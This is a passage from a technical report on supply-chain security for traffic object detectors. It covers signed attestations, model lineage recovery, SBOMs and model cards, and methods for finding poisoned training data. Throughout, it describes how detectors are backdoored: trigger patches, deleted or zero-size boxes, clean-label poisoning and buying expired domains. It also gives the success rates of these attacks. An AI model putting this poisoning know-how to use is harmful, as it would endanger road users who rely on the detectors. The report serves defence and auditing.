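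If the junction team had accepted only packages with a valid attestation from the project's usual workflow, it would have rejected 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 but installed 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. Pinning an earlier version by hash would have kept out all four until the team chose to update. Few users could have applied the attestation rule widely at the time, since only about 9% of PyPI's 360 most-downloaded packages had attestations for their latest release.

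Schulz and colleagues found no sign that the attacker had used a malicious model file. Security tools had flagged some Ultralytics models on Hugging Face, but the researchers concluded that these were false alarms. Woodruff called the project "very lucky" that the attacker had injected only a miner. Since teams use the same package to train detectors, altered code could in principle have planted a backdoor in the weights they produced, and the teams would then have signed the backdoored models themselves.

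### Accurate records of a poisoned model

A model trained on poisoned data can pass these checks even if nobody has broken into the supplier's systems. Suppose a labelling contractor alters the annotations in a tenth of the junction images, and the supplier, unaware of this, saves and hashes the result as version 7 of its dataset. The supplier then trains the detector on version 7 with untampered code and clean base weights. Its build service issues an attestation with the correct hashes, and an authorised employee signs the finished model.

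The junction team now runs every provenance check. The weights match their hash, and the supplier's signature is valid. The attestation names the expected workflow, and its chain leads back to version 7, whose hash also matches. The camera checks the weights again when it loads them and starts normally. Every record is true, but the detector may still miss pedestrians who wear a particular T-shirt, because none of the checks required anyone to compare an annotation with its image.

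Repeating the whole build would not help either. Liu and Tsai consider a verifier who can repeat a conversion exactly, which is a stronger check than reading an attestation. If the original weights are malicious and the conversion has not been tampered with, the verifier gets the same malicious model and learns nothing about the attack. Similarly, retraining the junction detector on version 7 would probably produce another backdoored detector, even if its weights differed from those of the first.

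Google's 2023 proposal listed data poisoning as a threat to machine-learning supply chains, but signatures help only indirectly. They can stop someone from changing the dataset after the supplier has approved it. If the supplier later discovers the altered annotations, good records show which detectors it trained on version 7, so it can warn the affected customers. CoSAI recommends tracing a model's history this way after an incident. It also says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

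A dishonest supplier can sign a false attestation, for example by training on a poisoned dataset and entering the hash of a clean one. CoSAI's approach is to hold signers responsible for their claims and trust them less if a claim turns out to be false, but that may be too late to protect the first customer. Trusted hardware could make such deception harder by signing a statement of which program ran on which inputs. *Atlas* (2025) proposes a framework for recording a model's whole life cycle, and Kliukovkin describes it as combining such hardware with transparency logs. This could reveal that the supplier had switched datasets, but it would not detect the altered annotations in version 7.

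### Inferring ancestry without records

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face lacked information about the models they came from. This gap becomes urgent if someone discovers a backdoor in popular base weights, since customised models can inherit it, as BadBone showed. The junction team would then want to know whether its detector descends from those weights.

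Fine-tuning usually changes weights much less than training from scratch, so a model tends to remain close to its parent. Horwitz and colleagues' method, MoTHer, measures the distance between two models as

d(u, v) = (1/L) Σ ‖uₗ − vₗ‖,

where uₗ and vₗ are the weights in layer l and L is the number of layers. In a family of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of parent-child links separating each pair. The distance doesn't show which model came first. For that, MoTHer measures how many extreme values the weights contain, since the number tends to rise during general pre-training and fall during specialised fine-tuning. An algorithm then finds the family tree that best fits both measurements.

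MoTHer did much worse when Falk, Meynent and colleagues tested it on image classifiers in *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025). Each test used 10 pre-trained models with 12 descendants apiece, giving 130 models and 120 true parent-child links. The researchers reported F1, which combines the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links found. F1 was 0.82 when the descendants differed only in how long they had trained. It fell to 0.09 with different random seeds and to zero with different optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the weights during training.

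The method was nevertheless 98.6% accurate in the optimiser test. The 130 models give 130 × 130 = 16,900 possible links if each model is also compared with itself, and only 120 of these are real, so a program that always answered "unrelated" would be 99.3% accurate. Buyers of an ancestry tool therefore need to know what share of real links it finds and how many of its reported links are false.

The junction team's task may be easier than the low F1 scores suggest, because the team mainly needs to know which base weights its detector came from. Falk and colleagues found that the original pre-trained models were about ten times as far from one another as from their own descendants, so the team may be able to identify the right family even if it gets the exact tree wrong. A link to compromised weights would be a good reason to reject the detector or examine it closely, but finding trusted weights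 would be weaker evidence of safety, because someone could have added a backdoor during fine-tuning.

*Neural Lineage* (Yu and Wang, 2024) addresses this narrower task with two methods for choosing a model's most likely parent from a list. The first estimates how fine-tuning would have changed each candidate and compares the result with the actual model. The second trains a neural network on known parent-child pairs. For small networks fine-tuned on pictures of clothing, the first method chose correctly at most 27% of the time and the second about 98%. Yu and Wang also applied their approach to object detectors. Both methods always choose the best match on the list, so they will name the wrong parent if the real one is missing.

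Research on language models offers stronger statistical tests. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests whether two models began from separate random weights by calculating the probability of seeing such similarity if they did. The tests found every related pair among the 210 pairs of 21 models. These probabilities depend on assumptions about the models' design and training. A second version still works after deliberate changes to the weights, but its probabilities are no longer exact.

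A tester with only query access has to compare the models' behaviour. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 90% to 95% of the links between models that its method identified were real, and that it found 80% to 90% of the real links. At those rates, a tester would miss 10 to 20 of every 100 descendants of a compromised model. The figures don't apply directly to an object detector, which returns bounding boxes instead of text. *Stemma* (2026), another behavioural test for language models, assumes that nobody has altered the suspect model or its interface to evade the test, but a supplier that wants to hide a detector's origin has good reason to do so.

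## What software bills of materials and model cards reveal

If the supplier had recorded which models the junction team's detector was derived from, the team would not have to infer this from the weights. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a system's components, which for an AI system can include models and datasets. A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's data, intended use, evaluation and limits. The supplier usually writes both. A signature can show who wrote them and that nobody has altered them since, but someone still has to check whether the contents are true.

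### What the G7 asks suppliers to list

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argued in 2023 that software bills of materials should include AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published joint guidance on how to do this, *Software Bill of Materials for AI: Minimum Elements*. The French agency, ANSSI, calls the contents "minimum requirements" in its notice of 13 May, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), but the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group states that they are not mandatory.

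The guidance sorts the information into seven clusters, which cover the SBOM itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance indicators. These fields are the most useful for tracing the junction detector's origin:

| Field | What the supplier could enter | How the team could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | SHA-256 hash of the weights file | Match the entry to the file on the camera |
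| Model producer | Companies that pre-trained and fine-tuned the model | See who had access to the weights |
| Model description | The base model and any known derivatives | Trace parents and descendants |
| Dataset hash | Hash of version 7 of the junction images | Identify the version the supplier claims to have used |
| Dataset provenance | Sources of the images, and how they were collected and labelled | See who could have altered images or boxes |
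| Infrastructure software | Libraries and frameworks needed to run the detector | Find systems that use a compromised package |
| Security controls | Steps taken to curate the training data | Learn which checks the supplier says it made |
| Vulnerability referencing | Link to a database of known weaknesses | Look for warnings about this model |

The base model has no separate field. The G7 lists lineage among its examples for the model description, alongside intended use and known weaknesses, so a supplier could fill that field with a paragraph about accuracy at night and leave out the base model. The dependency field in the metadata cluster is a better place for it, since a supplier can record there that one component is largely derived from another. A program can search such an entry much more easily than prose.

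The dataset hash is also somewhat coarse for object detectors. The G7's example is a single hash of the dataset file, but a detection dataset usually consists of thousands of images and their annotations. If the supplier hashes them all as one archive, the team can tell that versions 7 and 8 differ but not which bounding boxes changed. A separate hash for each file would narrow the search to the altered annotation files.

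The guidance has no specific field for the result of a backdoor scan. A supplier could report the result under security metrics, for which the G7 gives the example of resistance to manipulation by third parties, but few buyers would know to look there.

Someone other than a model's producer can write its SBOM. A buyer could generate one from the delivered files, but would have to mark much of the training information as unknown. The G7 therefore asks SBOM authors to name themselves and to state at which stage they generated the SBOM. It also warns that an SBOM alone does not secure a supply chain, and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

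### The general elements of July 2026

The G7 fields supplement the ordinary SBOM, which CISA and 17 partner agencies updated on 29 July 2026. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) contains 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, including its author, signature and date. The other eight give each component's name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash, hash algorithm and relationships to other components. The agencies added no fields for AI and refer readers to the G7 guidance instead.

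Their definition of a dependency makes the ordinary SBOM a poor record of what a model was derived from. One component depends on another if it needs the other to operate. The junction detector needs its image-processing libraries to run, so they belong on the list. It does not need its base checkpoint, the saved set of weights from which fine-tuning began, so a supplier could arguably follow the July elements fully without mentioning it. CISA also allows SBOM authors to leave out files that are not code, which might include the training images and annotations.

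Teams use SBOMs to rule out problems. Under CISA's guidance, a team that cannot find a flawed component in its SBOM should be able to assume the flaw does not affect it. That assumption is reasonable for a library. During the Ultralytics compromise, a team with a complete SBOM could have seen at once whether it had one of the malicious versions. The assumption fails for a suspect base checkpoint, because the supplier may have left the checkpoint out of the SBOM, thinking it didn't belong there.

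Suppliers should issue a new SBOM with every release, correct errors promptly, and state whether missing information is unknown or withheld. If the junction detector's supplier marks the training data as withheld, the team can ask for it under a confidentiality agreement. It is much worse if the supplier marks the base model as unknown, because then even the supplier can't say what its detector inherited.

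Nobody routinely checks whether SBOMs and model cards are accurate. CISA treats the accuracy and completeness of an SBOM as outside the scope of the minimum elements, and suggests that recipients use source-code repositories or binary analysis tools to look for unlisted components. A binary analysis tool might find an undeclared library in the camera's software, but it is much less useful for checking the dataset entry, because a weights file contains no list of the training images.

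### A sample entry for a traffic-sign detector

Suppliers mostly write SBOMs in one of two formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) made CycloneDX 1.7 an international standard in December 2025, and its scope explicitly includes machine-learning models. The example below follows the structure in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards*. The detector, its supplier and the figures are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

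```json
{
  "components": [
    {
      "bom-ref": "sign-detector-2.1",
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "publisher": "Example Vision",
      "name": "sign-detector",
      "version": "2.1",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "7c1e..." }],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          {
            "type": "machine-learning-model",
            "name": "street-base",
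            "version": "1.4",
            "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "a93f..." }]
          }
        ]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "task": "object-detection",
          "datasets": [{ "ref": "sign-images-7" }]
        },
        "quantitativeAnalysis": {
          "performanceMetrics": [
            { "type": "mAP@0.5", "value": "0.81" },
            { "type": "recall", "value": "0.93", "slice": "stop sign" }
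          ]
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "bom-ref": "sign-images-7",
      "type": "data",
      "name": "sign-images",
      "version": "7",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "52d0..." }]
    }
  ]
}
```

The first component is the detector. Its "pedigree" section lists the base checkpoint, street-base 1.4, and that file's hash. The "datasets" line refers to the second component, version 7 of the training images. The metrics are part of a model card embedded in the SBOM.

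CycloneDX's own example, which describes a text-to-speech model, gives no hash for the model, its ancestor or its dataset, and lists the dataset's version only as "SNAPSHOT". A supplier who copied this example would name all three without identifying the exact files, so the team could not tell whether the supplier had trained on the images before or after a contractor altered them.

In SPDX, the supplier would express the same facts as relationships between items. SPDX's *RelationshipType* includes "descendantOf" for the link from the detector to street-base, "trainedOn" for the link to the training images and "testedOn" for the link to the evaluation set. A supplier can also use "hasDataFile" to attach a model file to an application. By SPDX's definition, "hasDataFile" does not imply a dependency, so a search program that follows only dependencies could miss the detector.

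A supplier can conform to the format without recording these links, because the conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* profile, the part of the standard for AI systems, concern only licences. A supplier can also describe the training data and any fine-tuning in SPDX's free-text field *informationAboutTraining*. A person can read such a description, but a program searching hundreds of SBOMs may not recognise "we started from the usual street model" as a reference to street-base 1.4.

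### Tracing the descendants of a withdrawn checkpoint

Suppose the publisher of the checkpoint street-base 1.4 withdraws it because researchers suspect a backdoor. A city runs six vision models, keeps an SBOM for each and wants to know which of them descend from that checkpoint.

The city's team first uses the withdrawn file's hash to search every SBOM for models that list the file as an ancestor. Because a supplier may name only the immediate parent, the team then searches for models that list any of those models as an ancestor, and repeats this until it finds nothing new. The team should also search by name and version, since the publisher may have released the same weights in several file formats, each with its own hash. Finally, it compares the results with the hashes of the files its cameras load, because an SBOM may describe a version no longer in service.

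The hypothetical results might look like this:

| Model in service | Parent given in its SBOM | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sign detector 2.1 | street-base 1.4, with matching hash | Descendant |
| Sign detector 2.1, converted for a camera chip | Sign detector 2.1 | Descendant, found in the second search |
| Pedestrian detector 3.0 | "street-base", with no version or hash | Possible descendant |
| Bus-lane detector 1.2 | None | Unknown |
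| Queue detector 2.0 | Withheld | Unknown until the supplier answers |
| Parking detector 4.0 | A different base model, with its hash | No recorded link |

The search finds two definite descendants of street-base 1.4. Three of the other four models could also descend from it, and counting blanks as "no" would wrongly rule them out. The converted detector appears only because someone gave it its own entry. If the engineers had converted the file without recording its parent, its new hash would not have matched any entry.

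For the three uncertain models, the team can ask the suppliers and measure how far each model's weights are from those of the withdrawn checkpoint. The comparison would probably not reveal distillation, in which developers train a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one, because the two models may have quite different weights. The team would depend on the supplier to disclose it. The G7's description of lineage includes models used for distillation.

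The team can use the list of descendants to decide which detectors to examine, but the list doesn't show which ones are dangerous, because fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor in some of them. The team might reasonably take the two known descendants out of service before examining them, at least where a missed sign could cause an accident. The parking detector isn't proven safe either, because its entry is still only the supplier's unverified claim.

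### Model cards and dataset documentation

*Model Cards for Model Reporting*, published by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues in 2019, proposed that developers publish a short document with each trained model, giving its intended uses and its test results for different groups of people and different conditions. One of the paper's examples is a model that detects smiles in photographs. The proposed card has sections on the model's details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. If developers cannot fully describe the training data, the paper asks for at least basic information about its distribution. It mainly addresses unsuitable or unfair use of a model, not sabotage.

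*Datasheets for Datasets*, a companion paper by Gebru and colleagues, proposes that dataset creators document why they made a dataset, what it contains and how they collected, cleaned and labelled the examples. For the junction images, a datasheet could reveal that an outside contractor drew all the pedestrian boxes. SPDX's *Dataset* profile records similar information in machine-readable form, including how the creators prepared the dataset.

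SBOMs can now include or link to model cards. According to HexDocs' *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.ModelCard*, which reproduces the CycloneDX 1.7 definitions, a supplier should include a model card with any machine-learning model it lists, but is not required to. The G7 suggests linking to the card instead, and CISA mentions model cards and data cards as possible sources of further supply-chain information.

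Published model cards are often incomplete. Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 of them from Hugging Face for *What's documented in AI?* (2024). Developers filled in the training section most consistently but often left out evaluation, limitations and environmental impact. A tester looking for baseline scores will often find none. Horwitz and colleagues found that information about a model's ancestry is often missing too.

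A model card's completeness is much easier to measure than its accuracy. Anyone can count empty sections, but an outsider would need the images, the training records and probably the developer's cooperation to confirm that the developer trained a detector on the stated images. A high completion rate therefore wouldn't show that the cards are accurate.

Some entries are still useful to a tester, and a few can be checked directly:

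| Entry | Use | Can the tester check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on clean images, by class | Baseline for the tester's own results | Yes, with suitable test images |
| Class names and their order | Detect a changed label file | Yes, by running the detector on known objects |
| Base model | Search for descendants and compare weights | Partly, if the base weights are available |
| Number of training examples per class | Interpret weak classes and supply a scanner | Only with the training annotations |
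| Known limitations | Choose difficult test conditions | Partly, by testing those conditions |
| "We removed suspicious images" | Question to put to the supplier | No, without the data and records |
| "Robust to manipulation" | Question to put to the supplier | Not without a stated test |

The sample entry gives an assumed recall of 0.93 for stop signs, meaning that the detector found 93% of the stop signs in the supplier's test images. Suppose the team tests the detector on 200 stop signs of its own. If the same recall holds for these images and each sign is an independent trial, the detector should find about 200 × 0.93 = 186, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.93 × 0.07), or about 3.6. A result of 184 would be unremarkable, but 160 would be far outside the expected range, and the team should then check whether it has the right file or whether its images are harder than the supplier's.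 A close match would confirm the supplier's claim about accuracy but offer almost no evidence against a backdoor.

The number of examples per class helps explain weak results. If the supplier had 12,000 stop signs but only 300 no-entry signs, poor performance on no-entry signs would probably reflect a lack of data, while the same performance on stop signs would need another explanation. DistScan, the scanner developed by Wang and colleagues, also uses the class frequencies of the training data. The G7 has a field for a dataset's statistical properties, but its examples are general, such as the mean and variance, so a buyer should ask specifically for class counts. A dishonest supplier could give false counts, which the team could not easily detect without the annotations.

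### Which documents the law requires

The G7 guidance and the July 2026 elements do not themselves create legal obligations for suppliers. A more detailed guideline from the German cybersecurity agency BSI, *TR-03183-2* (2025), sets minimum versions of CycloneDX and SPDX, but the agency described it in a presentation as recommended, not obligatory (BSI, 2024). Model cards, in the form that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, are also voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that the G7 guidance may nevertheless become a reference point for procurement and contracts. A buyer can make the fields it needs binding by writing them into the purchase agreement.

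The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires an SBOM for hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, which would normally include a networked camera sold in the EU. Manufacturers must include the SBOM in their technical documentation, and it must cover at least the product's top-level dependencies. This duty applies from 11 December 2027, although manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. Before the act was adopted, BSI explained that manufacturers would not have to publish the SBOM, only give it to market surveillance authorities on request. The junction team may therefore never see it unless its contract requires access. Even then, a list of top-level software dependencies might not include the base checkpoint or the training images.

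The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems, including AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, to provide technical documentation that describes the training data's provenance and labelling and explains how they used any pre-trained systems from third parties. The act does not prescribe an SBOM or a model card, so a supplier could meet these duties in an ordinary report. For most uses that the act lists as high-risk, including road traffic, the supplier carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body.

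These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that amendments in force since 27 July had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation. Traffic management is one of the listed uses. A city buying a junction detector in October 2026 will therefore get the base model's hash, the dataset version and the class counts only if it asks for them.

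## Looking for poison in the training data

A city that obtains the training images and annotations through its contract can check them directly for poison. Researchers have studied this much less for object detectors than for image classifiers. Reese and colleagues note that the TrojAI programme left poisoned datasets out of its scope. Several of the available methods therefore come from image classification, where each picture has one label, and may work less well on street scenes.

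### Traces in the images and annotations

Most attackers who poison detection data add a trigger to some images and change the annotations to match. An attacker might draw a "pedestrian" box around a patch on an empty stretch of road to make the model detect pedestrians who aren't there, or delete objects' boxes to make the model miss them. Dunnett and colleagues describe the UBA attack, which instead sets the boxes' width and height to zero. *ShrinkBox* (2025) covers an attack on box size, which could make a car seem farther away to a driver-assistance system that uses the box to estimate distance.

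| Intended effect | Trace in the training set | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label on one object | Correct box, wrong class, patch on the object | An annotator confused two classes |
| Wrong labels across the image | Every box has the same class, whatever it contains | A faulty label file |
| Missing object | Visible object with no box, or a box of zero width or height | An overlooked object or a conversion error |
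| Ghost object | Box around a patch and nothing else | A box saved with the wrong image |
| Badly sized box | Box covers only part of the object | Careless drawing |
| Any of these effects | The same patch in many unrelated images | A watermark or dirt on the lens |

Honest annotators make the same mistakes. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) sorts them into missing boxes, wrong classes, badly placed boxes and boxes around background. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated 5,000 COCO images and found 40% more objects than the original annotators had marked. Even among clear objects at least 40 pixels tall, missing boxes amounted to 7.3% of the original number of boxes and wrong classes to 0.3%.

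Suppose the junction dataset has 10,000 images and 70,000 boxes, and an attacker deletes 100 boxes. At COCO's measured rate of 7.3%, honest annotators would have missed about 5,110 clear objects, so the attacker would be responsible for about one missing box in 52. If the attacker changed 100 class labels instead, and honest annotators made about 210 labeling mistakes, the attacker's changes would be nearly a third of the wrong labels. That share could be much lower, because an expert review of a small COCO sample found that 3.9% of labels were wrong, give or take 2.5 points. At that rate, the attacker's changes would be about one wrong label in 28.

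A single bad annotation is poor evidence of an attack. The team should look for errors that have something in common, such as a patch, an annotator or the same wrong class.

### Clean-label poisoning

Some attackers change only the images, so every annotation remains correct. *Attacking by Aligning* (Cheng, Hu and Cheng, 2023) demonstrated two such attacks on object detectors. In one, the trigger appears in the background of training images, away from any bounding box, and the detector learns to treat it as background. The detector then fails to report objects that carry the trigger. In the other, the trigger appears on objects of one class, and the detector later reports that class wherever the trigger appears.

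The first attack hid 93% of the tested objects from a YOLOv3 detector when 5% of COCO's training images were altered, and 44% when 1% were altered. The second attack produced false "hair dryer" boxes on 99% of triggers after the researchers altered only 0.16% of the images, or about 190 out of 118,000. That share was so small because hair dryers are rare in COCO and the researchers put the trigger on all of them. Doing the same to a common class such as "person" would require altering far more images.

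The disappearance attack was less effective on other detectors. After altering every training image, Cheng and colleagues hid 77% of objects from Faster R-CNN and 51% from DETR. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated the attack with triggers scaled to the size of each object, it hid only 32% to 38% of objects on the three detectors they tried. With the important exception of the false hair dryers, this fits the pattern in image classification, where, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks generally need more poisoned examples and succeed less often.

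Clean-label examples pass label checks, as *Mirage* (2026) notes for detectors that use laser scans, but a person may still notice them. In their main tests, Cheng and colleagues used opaque patches of coloured noise, which a reviewer could see by looking at the whole image and not just the boxes.

### Checking files, values and boxes

The junction team should start with the recorded hashes because this check is quick and exact. If the supplier kept a hash for every file in versions 6 and 7 of the dataset, the team can list the annotation files that changed and read those first. Unexplained changes to 900 files from one contractor would be a good lead. This check will not find poison added before the first hashes were recorded.

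A short script can then search for impossible values, such as boxes without width or height, coordinates outside the image and class numbers that aren't on the list. This would expose the zero-size boxes left by UBA, along with any produced by faulty conversion software. An attacker can avoid the check by deleting the boxes. In the COCO tests by Dunnett and colleagues, the version with deleted boxes worked almost as well as the original against DINO, hiding 97% of objects compared with 98%, and slightly better against FCOS.

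Finding deleted boxes requires some idea of what the annotations should contain. *ObjectLab* (Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller, 2023) compares the annotations with a trained detector's predictions and ranks images by signs of overlooked objects, badly placed boxes and wrong classes. The team should use a detector trained on other data, because one trained on the suspect images may have learned the backdoor, and its predictions would then match the altered annotations.

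Methods that look for high-loss annotations, which a detector fits poorly during training, have the same problem. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* notes that poisoned examples often have a low loss early in training. A team that trained on the suspect data and reviewed only the high-loss annotations could therefore miss the poison.

Even with an independent detector, the comparison takes a lot of work. Penquitt and colleagues tested several methods on real annotation errors. The best method, also one of the simplest, was to review the predictions that match no annotation, starting with the most confident. On COCO, it found 51% of the errors, and 38% of the boxes it flagged were real errors. They counted 24,209 errors in the 5,000 images, including those on small objects. At these rates, a reviewer would examine about 32,600 boxes to find about 12,400 errors. Reviewing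 every unmatched prediction would find 98% of the errors, but the reviewer would have to check more than a million boxes, of which only about one in 50 would be an error.

An earlier study by the same group, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), examined pedestrian labels in KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, and found that even the best methods missed up to 66% of the errors. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) reports that a model trained on deliberately created errors outperformed earlier methods. These studies measured annotation errors, not attacks. A deleted box around a large, clear pedestrian should be easier to find than a missing box around the small, distant objects that annotators usually overlook, but the studies do not show how much easier.

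### Searching for repeated patches

If the annotations are correct, the team has to examine the images themselves. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) finds patches in detection datasets without access to the model. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. The network learns from ordinary photographs, so it tends to rebuild an artificial patch badly. AutoDetect measures the average error in every 25×25-pixel region of a 320×320-pixel image and takes the highest. It flags the image if this error is unusually high compared with the highest regional errors in a small set of trusted images. For a dataset of military and civilian vehicles, 99 trusted images were enough.

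The researchers measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AutoDetect scored 0.965 on COCO, 0.970 on PASCAL VOC and 0.941 on the vehicle images. Three methods designed to find defects in factory products scored about 0.5 on COCO, probably because photographs of everyday scenes vary more than products on a production line.

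Small patches were much harder to find. With 25-pixel regions, AUROC on COCO fell to 0.80 for a 20-pixel patch and 0.53 for a 15-pixel one. Using 15-pixel regions raised the score for the 15-pixel patch to 0.83, but a defender doesn't know the patch size in advance. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches can plant an effective backdoor, but in their own tests a 10-pixel patch gave the highest attack success rate, 39%, when they poisoned 30% of the vehicle images used to train YOLOv10. They suspect that the mislabelled examples caused much of this effect, because the detectors often made the same mistake on images without a patch.

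Half of the images in the AutoDetect tests were poisoned, far more than the junction team would expect. The method was 95% accurate on VOC, but only overall accuracy was measured. Suppose it catches 95% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If 100 of the 10,000 junction images are poisoned, it would flag 95 poisoned images and 495 clean ones, so about 16% of the flagged images would be poisoned.

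The reviewer now has 590 images to check instead of 10,000. AutoDetect scores each image separately, so the reviewer should cut out the suspicious regions and group those that look alike. The same chessboard in 95 unrelated street scenes would be easy to spot, although logos and road signs would form groups too. The method was designed for patches, and its developers don't expect it to work well on other triggers, such as a tint across the whole image. They didn't test whether removing the flagged images and retraining would prevent the backdoor.

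### Clusters in the model's internal features

Two influential methods from 2018 look for poison in the features that a classifier computes from each image before assigning it a class. Both require the defender to first train a model on the suspect data.

The first method, spectral signatures, was developed by Tran, Li and Madry. For each class, the defender calculates the average feature vector μ and the direction v in which the images vary most. Each image x, with features f(x), then gets the score

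s(x) = ((f(x) − μ) · v)².

Poisoned images tend to lie far from the average in this direction, so the defender removes those with the highest scores. According to *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019), this works when the average features of clean and triggered images are far enough apart. *Backdoor Learning* (2020) describes a later method, SPECTRE, which makes the difference easier to see by using an estimate of normal variation that outliers distort less.

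In activation clustering, the defender reduces the features to 10 to 15 numbers per image and splits each class into two clusters. Suppose the "speed limit" class contains real speed-limit signs and stop signs with a Post-it. The model gives both groups the same label for different reasons, so they may form separate clusters. Because the algorithm produces two clusters even when the class is clean, the defender can check a cluster by training another model without it and using that model to classify the images left out. If the new model classifies most of them as stop signs, they are probably poisoned.

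Newer filters work very well on some classification data. *IBD-PSC* (2024) reports finding all the poisoned examples in CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, with almost no false alarms. After the researchers removed these examples and retrained the model, each of the three attacks they tested succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that a model retrained without the most unusual 10% of a web-crawled set of images and captions resisted the backdoor and lost little accuracy. Discarding 10% of the junction images would be riskier, because the unusual ones might include most of the wheelchair users.

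Recent defences for object detectors mostly use methods other than clustering. AutoDetect examines the raw images, and Zeng and colleagues' ODPure tries to remove triggers from images once the detector is in use. Clustering is harder to apply to detection data because each image may contain several objects, so the defender needs separate features for each box. If an attacker deletes an object's box, the object belongs to no class and the defender would never cluster it. In the hair-dryer attack, every training example of the class carried the trigger, so there were no clean examples to form a second cluster.

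### Datasets made of web links

Some datasets contain only links to images, along with their labels or captions, and each user downloads the images separately. An attacker who buys an expired domain can therefore replace the images that its links lead to. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how cheaply this could be done to ten datasets of faces or captioned images. For $1,000, an attacker could have gained control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Older datasets were easier targets because more of their domains had expired.

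The attacker in this case controls the images but not the labels. In a detection dataset, the published boxes would stay the same when the attacker changed a picture. If the new picture showed a different scene, the boxes would no longer fit, and comparing them with an independent detector's output should reveal the change. The boxes would still fit if the attacker served the original photograph with a small patch added.

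Carlini and colleagues recommend that dataset publishers provide a hash for every image, and the maintainers of six of the ten datasets they studied now do so. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, since a website may have resized, cropped or re-encoded the picture. The hashes protect a team only if it rejects mismatched images, so it will lose some harmless ones too.

If the supplier provides only links to its training images, the images the junction team downloads today may differ from those used for training. The team could then audit clean images even though the detector had learned from poisoned ones. The team should ask for the supplier's saved copy and check that its hash matches the dataset hash in the build attestation.

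### How many images to inspect

The team can also look at a random sample. If a share p of the images is poisoned, the chance of drawing at least one in a sample of n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n must be at least

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

This gives a sample of 299 images at a poisoning rate p of 1%, and 2,995 at 0.1%. If the reviewer recognises only half of the poisoned images they see, the team has to use p/2 in place of p, which roughly doubles the sample.

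| Poisoning rate | Sample if the reviewer recognises every poisoned image | Sample if the reviewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.16% | 1,871 | 3,744 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The 10% rate is at the lower end of what Zeng and colleagues used, and 0.16% is the rate in the hair-dryer attack. The recognition rates are assumed. If the trigger is an invisible image-wide change and the annotations are correct, no sample is large enough.

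These figures are for a very large dataset. In a set of 10,000 images with 10 poisoned ones, a random sample of about 2,600 would give a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned image, because the reviewer never draws the same image twice. The team can save much more time if it has reason to suspect one batch. If all 10 poisoned images were among 1,000 from an outside contractor, a random sample of about 260 from that batch would give the same chance. The supplier's dataset documentation may show which batch to choose.

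The time required is manageable at the higher poisoning rates. In the KITTI study, Penquitt and colleagues paid for 11 people to judge whether each box contained a pedestrian, which took about 38 seconds per box in total, or 3.4 seconds per answer. At that speed, and assuming an average of seven boxes per junction image, one person could check the boxes in 299 images in about two hours, or in 2,995 images in about 20 hours. Searching the rest of each image for missing boxes and patches would take longer.

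If the reviewer finds nothing in 299 images, the team can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the dataset contains poison the reviewer would have recognised. That would probably rule out a crude attack on a tenth of the dataset, but not one like the hair-dryer attack.

### Poison outside the dataset

The junction team could inspect every image in version 7, correctly conclude that it is clean, and still have a backdoored detector, because someone could have poisoned the base weights before the supplier fine-tuned them. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored detector on 21,000 clean images, and the trigger still produced false boxes nearly 100% of the time and hid objects more than 90% of the time. The poisoned images were in the original training set, which a supplier who downloads base weights may never see.

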